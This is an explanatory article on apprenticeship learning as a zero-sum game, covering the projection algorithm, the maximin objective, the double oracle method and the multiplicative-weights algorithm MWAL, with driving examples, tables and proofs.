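# Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning with multiplicative weights and linear programming

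## Learning from an expert without a reward function (to 2004)

In apprenticeship learning, a machine learning problem, an agent watches an expert perform a task and must find a way of acting that earns at least about as much reward as the expert, without knowing what the reward is. The standard example is learning to drive from a demonstration, because nobody can say exactly how much safety to trade for speed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the problem its usual mathematical form. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recast it as a game in which the learner chooses how to act and an adversary chooses the reward. Two methods for solving that game followed: an iterative algorithm that uses multiplicative weights, and a single linear program. With either method, the learner can sometimes outperform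 the expert, whereas the 2004 method allows this only within a small margin of error.

### The trouble with hand-written rewards

Abbeel and Ng list many things that a highway driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, requires a reward function that gives each of these a number. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write one down. Engineers they had talked to adjusted the numbers by hand until the behaviour looked right.

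In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, Syed (2010) chose a reward function by hand for a simulated car on a busy three-lane road. The car was meant to drive as fast as possible while avoiding other cars. Syed's first attempt gave 10 points for each time step at high speed, 5 for medium speed, 0 for slow speed and −100 for a collision. The best policy under that reward drove fast and hit nobody, but it spent all its time off the road, which Syed had forgotten to penalise. A penalty of 50 for leaving the road kept the car on it, but the car then hit another car every two seconds on average. Under the third reward function, the car drove at medium speed and still left the road. Under the fourth, it stayed on the road and did not crash. The failed attempts did no harm in a simulator, but Syed points out that they could be disastrous in a real car.

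Reward functions for automated driving have remained difficult to design by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight sanity checks for reward functions and treats trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes manual reward design for driving as error-prone, leading to unintended risk tolerances and rankings of outcomes that do not match human judgment.

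### States, features and weights

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. For the car, a state might record the positions and speeds of all nearby vehicles, and the actions might be steering and changing speed. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

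A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V(π) is the expected discounted total of the rewards it collects, and an optimal policy has the highest value. If R is known, standard methods such as value iteration compute an optimal policy. In apprenticeship learning, the learner has the MDP without R, along with observations of an expert who follows policy π_E. The learner must find a policy π with V(π) ≥ V(π_E) − ε for some small tolerance ε, where the unknown R determines both values.

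Abbeel and Ng made this tractable by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). A feature φᵢ is a numerical property of a state, here between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just collided or whether it is in the middle lane. (Features of state-action pairs work equally well.) The weight vector w is unknown, except that the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. The designer therefore has to specify the features but not their weights.

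The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the k features when the agent follows π:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The weights are constants, so they come outside the expectation:

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

Most of the theory relies on this identity. The k numbers in μ(π) determine the value of π whatever the weights are, so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good even if they choose quite different actions. Any reward function is a weighted sum if every state has its own feature, so the linearity assumption is less restrictive than it looks. But this makes k very large, and the guarantees below get worse as k grows. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum, the learner's loss grows only in proportion to the largest difference.

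The learner does not know the expert's feature expectations, μ_E = μ(π_E), and has to estimate them. It observes m trajectories, each the sequence of states from one run of the expert, adds up the discounted features along each, and averages:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾).

Real trajectories stop after some number of steps H. The missing tail is worth at most γᴴ/(1−γ) per feature, so with γ = 0.9 a run of 44 steps keeps that error below 0.1. As for the number of runs, Abbeel and Ng prove that

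m ≥ (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ)

is enough for their whole method to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1−δ. That is a cautious figure. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value) and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 12,000 trajectories. Their own driving experiments used one demonstration, two minutes long.

### Lotteries over policies, and zero-sum games

A stationary policy sets the probability of each action based only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, but five actions and twenty states already give about 95 trillion.

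A mixed policy is a lottery over stationary policies. The agent holds the lottery once, at the start, and then follows the winning policy for good. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are exactly λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂). A fresh coin flip at every step would not in general have this property, because the car would then visit different states. For a fixed reward a mixed policy never beats the best stationary one, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. Its use is to reach any point that lies between the feature expectations of policies the learner already has. (A single stationary policy can reach the same points, by way of the occupancy measures behind the 2008 linear program.)

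Game theory relies on the same device. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each entry in the matrix below is the amount the row player pays the column player.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the column player must commit to one column and the row player sees the choice, column B is safer and guarantees at least 1. If the row player must commit first instead, row 2 is safer and limits the payment to 2. Going first is therefore a disadvantage. This disadvantage disappears if the players can choose at random and the opponent sees the probabilities but not the draw. A column player who picks A with probability ¼ receives 1.5 on average against either row, and a row player who tosses a fair coin pays 1.5 on average against either column.

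In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that this happens in every such game. Write M for the matrix, p for the row player's probabilities and q for the column player's. The minimax theorem, from von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, states that

min over p of max over q of pMq = max over q of min over p of pMq.

The common number, 1.5 in the example, is the value of the game. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the opponent, and at least one best response is always a single row or column. Each player can find an optimal lottery by solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

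### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng started from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour, rather than from game theory. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal. The 2004 method avoids this problem because a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations achieves the same value as the expert under the true reward weights, even without knowing those weights.

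Abbeel and Ng gave two versions. One finds the weights by the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points. The other, the projection algorithm, is simpler and was slightly faster in their tests. It keeps a running point μ̄, which begins as the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the running point to the expert.
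2. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, and its feature expectations μ_new.
3. Draw the line through μ̄ and μ_new, and move μ̄ to the point on it that is closest to μ_E.
4. Stop if the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε.

In a simple driving example, the two features are speed and clearance from other vehicles, and γ = 0.9, so neither feature's discounted total can exceed 10. The expert's feature expectations are (5, 5), and the learner starts with a reckless policy at (8, 2). The weights become (−3, 3), which reward clearance and penalize speed; only their direction matters here. If the best policy for these weights is a timid one at (2, 8), the line from (8, 2) to (2, 8) passes through (5, 5), so the algorithm stops after one round with a mixed policy that is reckless on half of all journeys and timid on the other half. On average, this policy matches the expert's feature expectations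 exactly, though no single journey need resemble the expert's driving. The weights should not be read as evidence of what the expert wants, because they penalize speed only to correct the learner's first policy, which had more of it than the expert's.

Each round makes progress because the expert's behaviour is itself possible in the MDP. An optimal policy for w scores at least as high under w as the expert does, so μ_new lies at least as far in the direction of μ_E as μ_E does, and somewhere on the way to it the line comes closer to the expert than μ̄ was. The distance is at most √k/(1−γ) at the outset. As long as it exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by a factor no larger than √k/√(k + (1−γ)²ε²). In the restatement by Syed and Schapire, it follows that a number of rounds T of order

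(k/(ε(1−γ))²) ln(k/(ε(1−γ)))

is enough, or k ln k in its dependence on the number of features. Every round includes two expensive computations, an optimal policy and its feature expectations, so the count matters.

After the last round, a quadratic program (which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints) finds the probabilities for the final lottery, and at most k + 1 policies need a positive probability. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies found in the rounds and choose one. At least one of them is within ε of the expert under the true weights, but which one depends on those weights, which are unknown.

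Later papers tighten and extend this analysis within the same framework. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identifies the procedure as a slight variant of a 1956 method for convex optimisation, and this removes a logarithmic factor from the bound. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) obtains a bound that still grows as k log k when the planning step is only approximately optimal.

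Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer rounds than their bound allows. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, their proof gives a limit of about 6,900 rounds, but they stopped the driving experiments after 30. In a grid world of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards in a few of its 64 regions, their method approached the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while simply copying the expert's actions required many more. That comparison somewhat favors their method, because they scored the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, and a learner without the reward function could not have identified that policy.

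For the driving tests, one author demonstrated five styles in a simulator, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced each style recognisably. Its collision feature was 0.0001 against the nice driver's 0.0000, and 0.1332 against the nasty driver's 0.1167. It matched lane use less closely, scoring 0.32 on the middle-lane feature against the nasty driver's 0.47. These tests had no true reward, and the authors chose each policy by inspection, so the results show that the method can imitate a style but not how much value it preserves.

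### Almost as good, and almost as bad

The step from matching features to matching value is short. Let ψ be the mixed policy that the algorithm returns and w* the true weights. Then

|V(ψ) − V(π_E)| = |w*·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(ψ) − μ_E‖₂

≤ ε.

The first line uses V = w·μ for both policies. The second follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The third holds because the algorithm has brought the distance down to ε and the length of w* is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

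The absolute value on the left is the drawback because, as Syed and Schapire observed, it keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert as well as from doing much worse. The inequality holds for every permitted weight vector, including one that punishes collisions, so a learner that has matched a nasty driver scores about as badly as that driver under those weights. More rounds or more demonstrations only make the learner match the expert more closely. Syed's thesis gives a simpler feature-matching algorithm that needs no quadratic program and removes the logarithm of k from the bound, but its guarantee is also two-sided.

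Suppose the car in the example had a third policy, with feature expectations (7, 7), that drives faster than the expert and with more clearance. If the true weights are (½, ½), the expert's value is 5 and this policy's is 7. The projection algorithm never finds it, because under the weights (−3, 3) it scores 0 and the timid policy scores 18. The learner picks the timid policy, reaches (5, 5) and stops. Even if the algorithm were given the better policy, it would count it as an error, since (7, 7) is 2.8 units from the target. To prefer (7, 7), the learner would need the assumption that more speed and more clearance are both good. Syed and Schapire added this assumption by restricting the weights to nonnegative numbers.

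## The game between the learner and the reward weights (2007)

Syed and Schapire required the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1. Features may now lie between −1 and 1, so the designer puts the sign into the feature rather than the weight. A feature that records collisions, for instance, must use negative numbers so that a higher value is always better. Fixing the sum at 1 restricts the designer little, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which of two policies is better. Choosing the right features in advance is harder, and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) describes it as a nontrivial step.

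The reward weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution and can serve as one player's mixed strategy in a zero-sum game. The learner's mixed policy is the other player's strategy.

### The maximin objective

The learner's margin over the expert is the difference between their values. For a mixed policy ψ and weights w, it is w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. The learner does not know the true weights, so Syed and Schapire look for the mixed policy whose smallest possible margin is as large as possible:

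v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The learner commits to ψ, and an adversary who knows ψ then chooses the allowed weights under which ψ compares worst with the expert. The game value v* is the largest margin over the expert that the learner can guarantee for every allowed choice of weights.

The adversary never needs to spread the weight over several features. Write dᵢ for the learner's gain on feature i, which is the i-th entry of μ(ψ) minus the i-th entry of μ_E. The margin is then

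w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k,

a weighted average of the k gains. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, therefore write the objective without any weights at all:

v* = max over ψ of minᵢ dᵢ.

The learner tries to exceed the expert in every feature, and by as much as possible in the feature where its lead is smallest. Without the sign restriction on the weights, the adversary could also penalize the learner for exceeding the expert, so the learner could do no better than match the expert exactly.

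### The game matrix and an example

The matrix G of the game has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic stationary policy. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which policy πⱼ exceeds the expert on feature i:

G(i, j) = μᵢ(πⱼ) − μ_E,ᵢ.

The adversary chooses a row of the matrix G and the learner chooses a column. The entry in that cell is the learner's gain and the adversary's loss. A weight vector w is a probability distribution over rows, and a mixed policy ψ is a probability distribution over columns, so the learner's expected payoff is wGψ = w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. This expectation is the same whether the adversary draws one feature at random with probabilities w or fixes a reward function that weights the features by w.

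Consider a car with a single state that chooses among three actions at every step. Action a has a speed feature of 1 and a safety feature of 0.2, action b has 0.2 and 1, and action c has 0.3 and 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the feature expectations are 10 times these values: (10, 2) for always taking a, (2, 10) for b and (3, 3) for c. The expert always takes c. Subtracting (3, 3) from each pair gives the matrix:

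| | Always a | Always b | Always c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| Safety | −1 | 7 | 0 |

A learner that had to commit to one column would choose c and copy the expert, since a and b each risk a margin of −1. It can do better by choosing randomly between a and b. If it picks a with probability p and b otherwise, its expected margin is 8p − 1 on speed and 7 − 8p on safety. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = ½, where both are 3. Giving any probability to c would only pull the margins towards 0.

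No other lottery guarantees more. If the adversary puts weight ½ on each feature, columns a and b are worth 3 and column c is worth 0, so no lottery over them can exceed 3, and v* = 3. The half-and-half policy has feature expectations (6, 6) and is worth 6 under every allowed weight vector, while the expert's policy is worth 3.

If the projection algorithm starts from a, it reaches (6, 6) in its first round but then moves away from it. Because that point is 4.2 units from the expert, the next weights are (−3, −3), which penalize speed and safety equally. The algorithm then finds c and stops at the expert's value of 3.

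The margin of 3 is an average over the learner's random draw. If only safety matters and the draw is a, the learner earns 2 on that run and does worse than the expert. In this example the learner could avoid that risk by drawing again at every step, because there is only one state and the choice of action does not affect which state comes next.

Larger problems have the same structure but far too many columns to write down, because |S| states and |A| actions give |A|^|S| deterministic policies. The matrix has only k rows, and the multiplicative-weights algorithm that Syed and Schapire used exploits this difference.

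### Why the learner never has to do worse than the expert

A maximin policy would be of little use if v* could be negative. This possibility must be ruled out because the matrix contains only deterministic policies, and the expert's policy may be randomized.

Syed and Schapire's proof uses the minimax theorem to reverse the order of play:

v* = min over w of max over ψ of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

Suppose the adversary commits to some w and the learner then responds. The learner faces an MDP with the known reward w·φ, and every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy is one of the columns, and its value under w is at least that of the expert's policy. The maximum is therefore at least 0 for every w, including the one the adversary prefers.

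In a shorter argument from 2008, Syed and colleagues let the learner choose any stationary policy, randomised or deterministic. The expert's policy π_E is then an option with a gain of 0 on every feature, so the best option guarantees at least 0. This argument needs no minimax theorem, but it assumes that the expert's policy is stationary. The 2007 proof also covers an expert whose choices depend on earlier events, since an optimal policy does at least as well as any way of acting. The value v* is the same in both papers because randomised stationary policies and lotteries over deterministic ones can produce the same feature expectations. Syed kept to deterministic policies in the thesis because randomised ones would have given the matrix uncountably many columns.

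The learner's guarantee follows in three lines. Let ψ* be a mixed policy that achieves v*, and let w* be the true weights. Then

V(ψ*) − V(π_E) = w*·(μ(ψ*) − μ_E)

≥ min over w of w·(μ(ψ*) − μ_E)

= v*.

The second line holds because w* is one of the weight vectors the adversary could have chosen. So V(ψ*) ≥ V(π_E) + v*. Unlike the guarantee for the projection algorithm, this is only a lower bound.

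In practice the learner has only an estimate of μ_E. If each entry of the estimate is within ε of its true value, each entry of the matrix is off by at most ε. The value of the estimated game may then be up to ε below v*, and the learner's true margin may be up to ε below its estimated margin, so the guarantee weakens to V(π_E) + v* − 2ε.

Both orders of play give the same value, but computing the adversary's best weights and then planning for them may not produce the maximin policy. In the example those weights are (½, ½), and against them a, b and every lottery over the two score 3. A planner given only those weights might therefore return a, which guarantees no more than −1.

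Current work on inverse reinforcement learning often uses the reversed order and deals with these ties by adding a bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem

min over r of max over π of [the margin of π over the expert under reward r, plus β times the entropy of π],

where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are and β is positive. Each reward function then has exactly one best policy. With a small β, the best response to (½, ½) in the example takes a and b equally often and c rarely. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow linear rewards with weights of either sign, and their aim is to imitate the expert rather than to outperform it.

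### Hidden sensors and the double oracle method

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) described nearly the same game, without an expert, four years before Syed and Schapire. A robot has to cross a room it has already mapped while an opponent places sensors, such as cameras, to watch it. If the robot knew where the sensors were, it could assign a cost to each location visible to them and compute the lowest-cost path with standard methods. Because it cannot detect them, it works with a finite set of possible cost functions, one for each sensor placement, and looks for the probability distribution over paths with the lowest expected cost in the worst case.

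The 2007 paper does not cite the work of McMahan and his co-authors, but Syed says in the thesis that they "took a very similar approach". Each of their cost functions corresponds to a feature with its sign reversed. Their direct linear program also closely resembles the one that Syed, Bowling and Schapire published in 2008, apart from the expert's term.

McMahan and colleagues assume that the robot learns nothing about the costs while it moves, which they concede is their most limiting assumption. A robot that could notice a camera might check whether a route was being watched before taking it, but planning for such checks is a much harder problem. Apprenticeship learning shares the restriction because the learner never sees a reward.

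They tested the method on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, set up for robot laser tag with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles. In one case the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The robot's best strategy was to choose at random among several routes. The opponent's best strategy put 99% of the probability on four of the 32 placements.

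That few strategies matter is the idea behind their double oracle method, which never writes down the whole matrix. It keeps a short list of strategies for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's lottery in the small game, searching all strategies and not just the list.
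3. Add the two best responses to the lists.
4. Stop if neither list has grown.

At that point neither player can improve by choosing a strategy outside the list, so the lotteries for the small game are also optimal in the full game. In every round, the best responses give upper and lower limits on the game value, so the user can stop early and know how large the error could be.

In the car example, suppose the learner's list starts with a and the adversary's with speed. The adversary's best response to a is safety, which is added to its list. The adversary now puts all the weight on safety, and the learner's best response is b. Once the learner's list has a and b and the adversary's has both features, the small game has the half-and-half solution and a value of 3. Neither player has a better response outside the lists, so the method stops without ever listing c.

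McMahan and colleagues compared the method with solving the whole linear program directly:

| Grid cells | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest ratio exaggerates the double oracle method's speed advantage, because the linear-program solver was running out of memory on the 135 × 113 grid. On the two small problems, the method was 30 and 12 times as fast. Those timings exclude the overhead of calling the solver.

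The number of rounds has no good general limit. Syed objects in the thesis that the method is guaranteed only to finish in time proportional to the number of policies, which is exponential in the number of states. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that such slow cases exist. In one of their games, each player names a whole number below some limit. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best strategy is to name the highest number allowed, but the best response to a list of lower numbers is never more than one above the highest of them, so the highest number on the list rises by only one each round. If the players spell out their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, a game with a few dozen states can require billions of rounds.

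Zhang and Sandholm also report that in practice the method usually converges within tens or hundreds of rounds, and that variants of it have worked for the board game Barrage Stratego and the video game StarCraft. In their examples of slow convergence, both players have exponentially many strategies. The adversary in apprenticeship learning has only k strategies, so the examples do not show how slow the method could be in that setting.

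*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) combines double oracle with multiplicative weights, the technique Syed and Schapire chose instead. It updates the probabilities gradually rather than solving each small game exactly. Each new strategy gets the weight it would have earned if it had been included from the start, calculated from its payoff against the opponent's average play so far.

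### The case for planning for the worst weights

Syed and Schapire justify the adversary by arguing that maximising for the worst case is appropriate because the true weights are unknown. Syed's thesis expands on this with rock-paper-scissors. Playing rock against an opponent who favours scissors works only if the player knows about the habit and the opponent keeps to it. Assuming a perfectly adversarial opponent removes the risk of being too optimistic. Syed and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that v* is high in some cases where the expert's value is low. They describe the extra term in the guarantee as "a kind of insurance against bad experts".

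Apprenticeship learning treats the reward weights as an adversary's choice in order to obtain a guarantee that holds for all allowed weights, without a probability distribution over them. No one actually chooses the weights to work against the car, whereas the robot in the laser-tag hall had a real opponent. McMahan and colleagues describe a case between these two, in which three judges assess a welding robot, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision, and any of them can eliminate it. No judge is working against the robot, but its lowest score decides the outcome, so the right objective is to maximise that score.

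How much value the designer gives up by being cautious depends on what else the designer believes. In the car example, suppose every weight on speed from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Always taking a and the half-and-half policy are then both worth 6 on average. Always taking a falls below the expert's 3 whenever the weight on speed is under ⅛, while the half-and-half policy never does, so here the protection doesn't reduce the average value. If the designer has reason to expect a weight of about ¾ on speed, always taking a is worth about 8 and the half-and-half policy is still worth 6. The maximin objective doesn't take that expectation into account, and later critics of worst-case planning object to losses of this sort.

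## The multiplicative-weights algorithm (2007)

The matrix for the one-state car has three columns, so the maximin policy can be found with a few lines of arithmetic. In general the matrix has |A|^|S| columns, which is far too many for that in most problems. With five actions, twenty states and ten features, the matrix would take up about 7,600 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. In the grid world where Abbeel and Ng tested the projection algorithm, which has 16,384 cells and four actions, the number of columns has 9,865 digits. The standard linear program for a zero-sum game has a variable for every column, so no computer could store the program for this grid world.

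Syed and Schapire avoided writing out the matrix by using a method that Schapire and Yoav Freund had published in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). They called their algorithm MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning.

### Solving a game by playing it many times

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, a 1996 conference paper by Freund and Schapire, already describes the method. Two players play the same game for many rounds. In each round, the row player assigns a probability to every row, the column player responds, and the row player then learns how much it would have lost by playing each row against that response. The row player's average regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single row in hindsight. Freund and Schapire's rule makes this regret shrink towards 0 as the number of rounds grows, whatever the column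 player does.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, explain the rule with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and splits his stake among friends who bet for him. He wants to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. Each friend has a weight that sets his share of the stake. After each race, the gambler multiplies the weight by β^loss, where β and the loss are both between 0 and 1. A friend who loses nothing keeps the same weight, and larger losses reduce it more.

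In apprenticeship learning the rows are features, so this rule adjusts the reward weights on the adversary's behalf. The learner plays a best response in every round. One program plays both sides, and neither side needs the whole matrix:

- To find a best response to the weights w, the program computes an optimal policy for the reward w·φ. This is ordinary planning with a known reward.
- To update the weights, the program needs only the column that the learner has just chosen. Its entries are the k feature expectations of that policy minus the expert's. Solving k systems of linear equations, each with |S| unknowns, gives them exactly, and simulation gives estimates.

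The work in each round therefore grows with the number of states and actions rather than the number of policies. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of columns either, as Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) point out in their survey, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*.

Syed compares the method with fictitious play, a procedure from the early 1950s in which each player responds to the opponent's average strategy so far. Fictitious play also needs only best responses, but its convergence theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds, while Freund and Schapire's method has an explicit limit.

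### MWAL line by line

The user supplies the MDP without its reward function, an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations and the number of rounds T. The algorithm sets

β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T))

and gives every feature an initial weight W(i) = 1. It then repeats these steps T times:

1. Divide the weights W by their sum to get reward weights w that add up to 1.
2. Compute an optimal policy π for the reward w·φ.
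3. Compute the feature expectations μ of π.
4. For each feature i, calculate the rescaled payoff x(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ̂_E(i)) + 2)/4.
5. Multiply W(i) by β^x(i).

After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixed policy that follows each round's policy with probability 1/T. If the same policy came up in several rounds, its probabilities add up.

β sets the step size. With two features, β is about 0.895 for T = 100 and 0.988 for T = 10,000, so a longer run changes the weights more gradually. Because β depends on T, the user must choose the number of rounds in advance.

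Step 4 rescales the learner's gain over the expert because the theory of the update rule requires losses between 0 and 1. Features lie between −1 and 1, so a feature expectation lies between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), and the gain lies between −2/(1−γ) and 2/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives a number between −2 and 2, and adding 2 and dividing by 4 moves it into the required range. The added constant doesn't affect w, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which step 1 cancels.

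The algorithm uses the expert's data only in step 4. The planning step does not need this data because w·μ_E is the same for every policy the learner might choose.

After any number of rounds, W(i) equals β raised to the total payoff on feature i. The learner's gain is the adversary's loss, so a feature's weight falls when the learner has gained a lot on it. The features on which the learner has gained least, or fallen furthest behind the expert, end up with a larger share of the weight. The next planning step assigns more reward to those features, so the learner picks a policy that does better on them.

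Arora and colleagues admit that this may look backwards in optimisation, because a constraint loses weight when it is well satisfied. As a result, the algorithm concentrates on the constraints that are poorly satisfied. AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire's method for combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one, works similarly. Its rows are training examples, and the weight moves to the examples that the classifiers so far have got wrong.

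### The first rounds in the car example

In the car example, the feature expectations for speed and safety are (10, 2) for a, (2, 10) for b, and (3, 3) for the expert. With T = 100, β is 0.895. The gains of a over the expert, 7 for speed and −1 for safety, become payoffs of 0.675 and 0.475.

| Round | Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Value of a | Value of b | Policy chosen | Payoff on speed | Payoff on safety |
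|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 6.00 | 6.00 | a (tie) | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.4944 | 0.5056 | 5.96 | 6.04 | b | 0.475 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 6.00 | 6.00 | a (tie) | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.4944 | 0.5056 | 5.96 | 6.04 | b | 0.475 | 0.675 |

In round 1 the weights are equal, so a and b tie, and the planner returns a arbitrarily. Policy a gains 7 on speed and loses 1 on safety, so the weight on speed becomes 0.895^0.675 = 0.928 and the weight on safety becomes 0.895^0.475 = 0.949. After normalisation, safety has slightly more than half the weight, which makes b the better policy in round 2. Policy b loses 1 on speed and gains 7 on safety, so the weights become equal again and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has chosen each policy fifty times. The uniform mixture of these choices gives a and b equal probability and exceeds the expert by 3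 on both features, which is the game value.

The result is exact because the example is symmetric. Suppose b has a safety feature of 0.8 instead of 1, so that it gains 5 on safety rather than 7. The maximin policy now picks a with probability 3/7 and guarantees a margin of 17/7, or about 2.43. The weights that make a and b equally good are 3/7 on speed and 4/7 on safety, but the algorithm starts with equal weights. With T = 100, it chooses a in each of the first 13 rounds before the weight on speed has fallen far enough. It then chooses a in three of every seven rounds, which matches the maximin policy, but the early rounds still count in the average. The final mixture has 50 rounds of each policy and a worst margin of 2. With T = 1,000, it has 451 rounds of a and 549 of b, and a worst margin of 2.29. Ten times as many rounds reduce the shortfall from 0.43 to 0.13, or by a factor of about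 √10.

### Why the average policy is nearly optimal

The proof combines low regret for the weights with best responses for the policy, then averages over the rounds. For now, we assume the algorithm plans exactly and knows μ_E.

**Low regret.** Write L for the adversary's total loss, which is the sum of wₜ·xₜ over the rounds, and Lᵢ for the total it would have lost by putting all the weight on feature i. The argument follows the sum of the unnormalised weights W, which starts at k. For any x between 0 and 1, β^x is at most 1 − (1−β)x, because the curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Round t therefore multiplies the sum by at most 1 − (1−β)wₜ·xₜ, which is no larger than e^(−(1−β)wₜ·xₜ). After T rounds the sum is at most k·e^(−(1−β)L). It is also at least β^Lᵢ, since that is the weight of feature i alone. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

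L ≤ (Lᵢ ln(1/β) + ln k)/(1−β).

The choice of β is a compromise. A β close to 1 makes the term with ln k large, because the weights take a long time to move to the right features. A smaller β makes them overreact to each round and raises the factor in front of Lᵢ. With the formula for β in MWAL, the term with ln k comes to √(T ln k / 2) + ln k, and the raised factor adds at most √(T ln k / 2) to Lᵢ. Dividing by T gives

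L/T ≤ Lᵢ/T + √(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T.

The last two terms bound the average regret. Freund and Schapire note that nobody can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor if the losses may be arbitrary, though later algorithms for apprenticeship learning converge faster. To return to the original units, multiply by 4/(1−γ), which undoes the rescaling in step 4. Call the result R:

R = (4/(1−γ)) · (√(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T).

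The game value v* is the margin that the learner obtains with its best response when the adversary commits to the weights that are worst for the learner. In round t, the adversary commits to wₜ, which may be less harmful, and the learner plays its best response πₜ. The learner's margin under wₜ is therefore at least v* in every round, so its average margin is also at least v*.

**Averaging.** The feature expectations of the returned policy ψ are the average of those of π₁ to π_T. So

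v* ≤ (1/T) Σₜ [wₜ·μ(πₜ) − wₜ·μ_E]

≤ minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ [μᵢ(πₜ) − μ_E,ᵢ] + R

= minᵢ [μᵢ(ψ) − μ_E,ᵢ] + R

≤ V(ψ) − V(π_E) + R.

The first line follows from the best-response step, and the second from the regret bound applied to the feature on which the learner gained least. The third uses the definition of ψ. The last line holds because the true margin is never below the smallest gain on a single feature. Rearranging gives V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − R, and R falls towards 0 as T grows. Freund and Schapire used the same reasoning in a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

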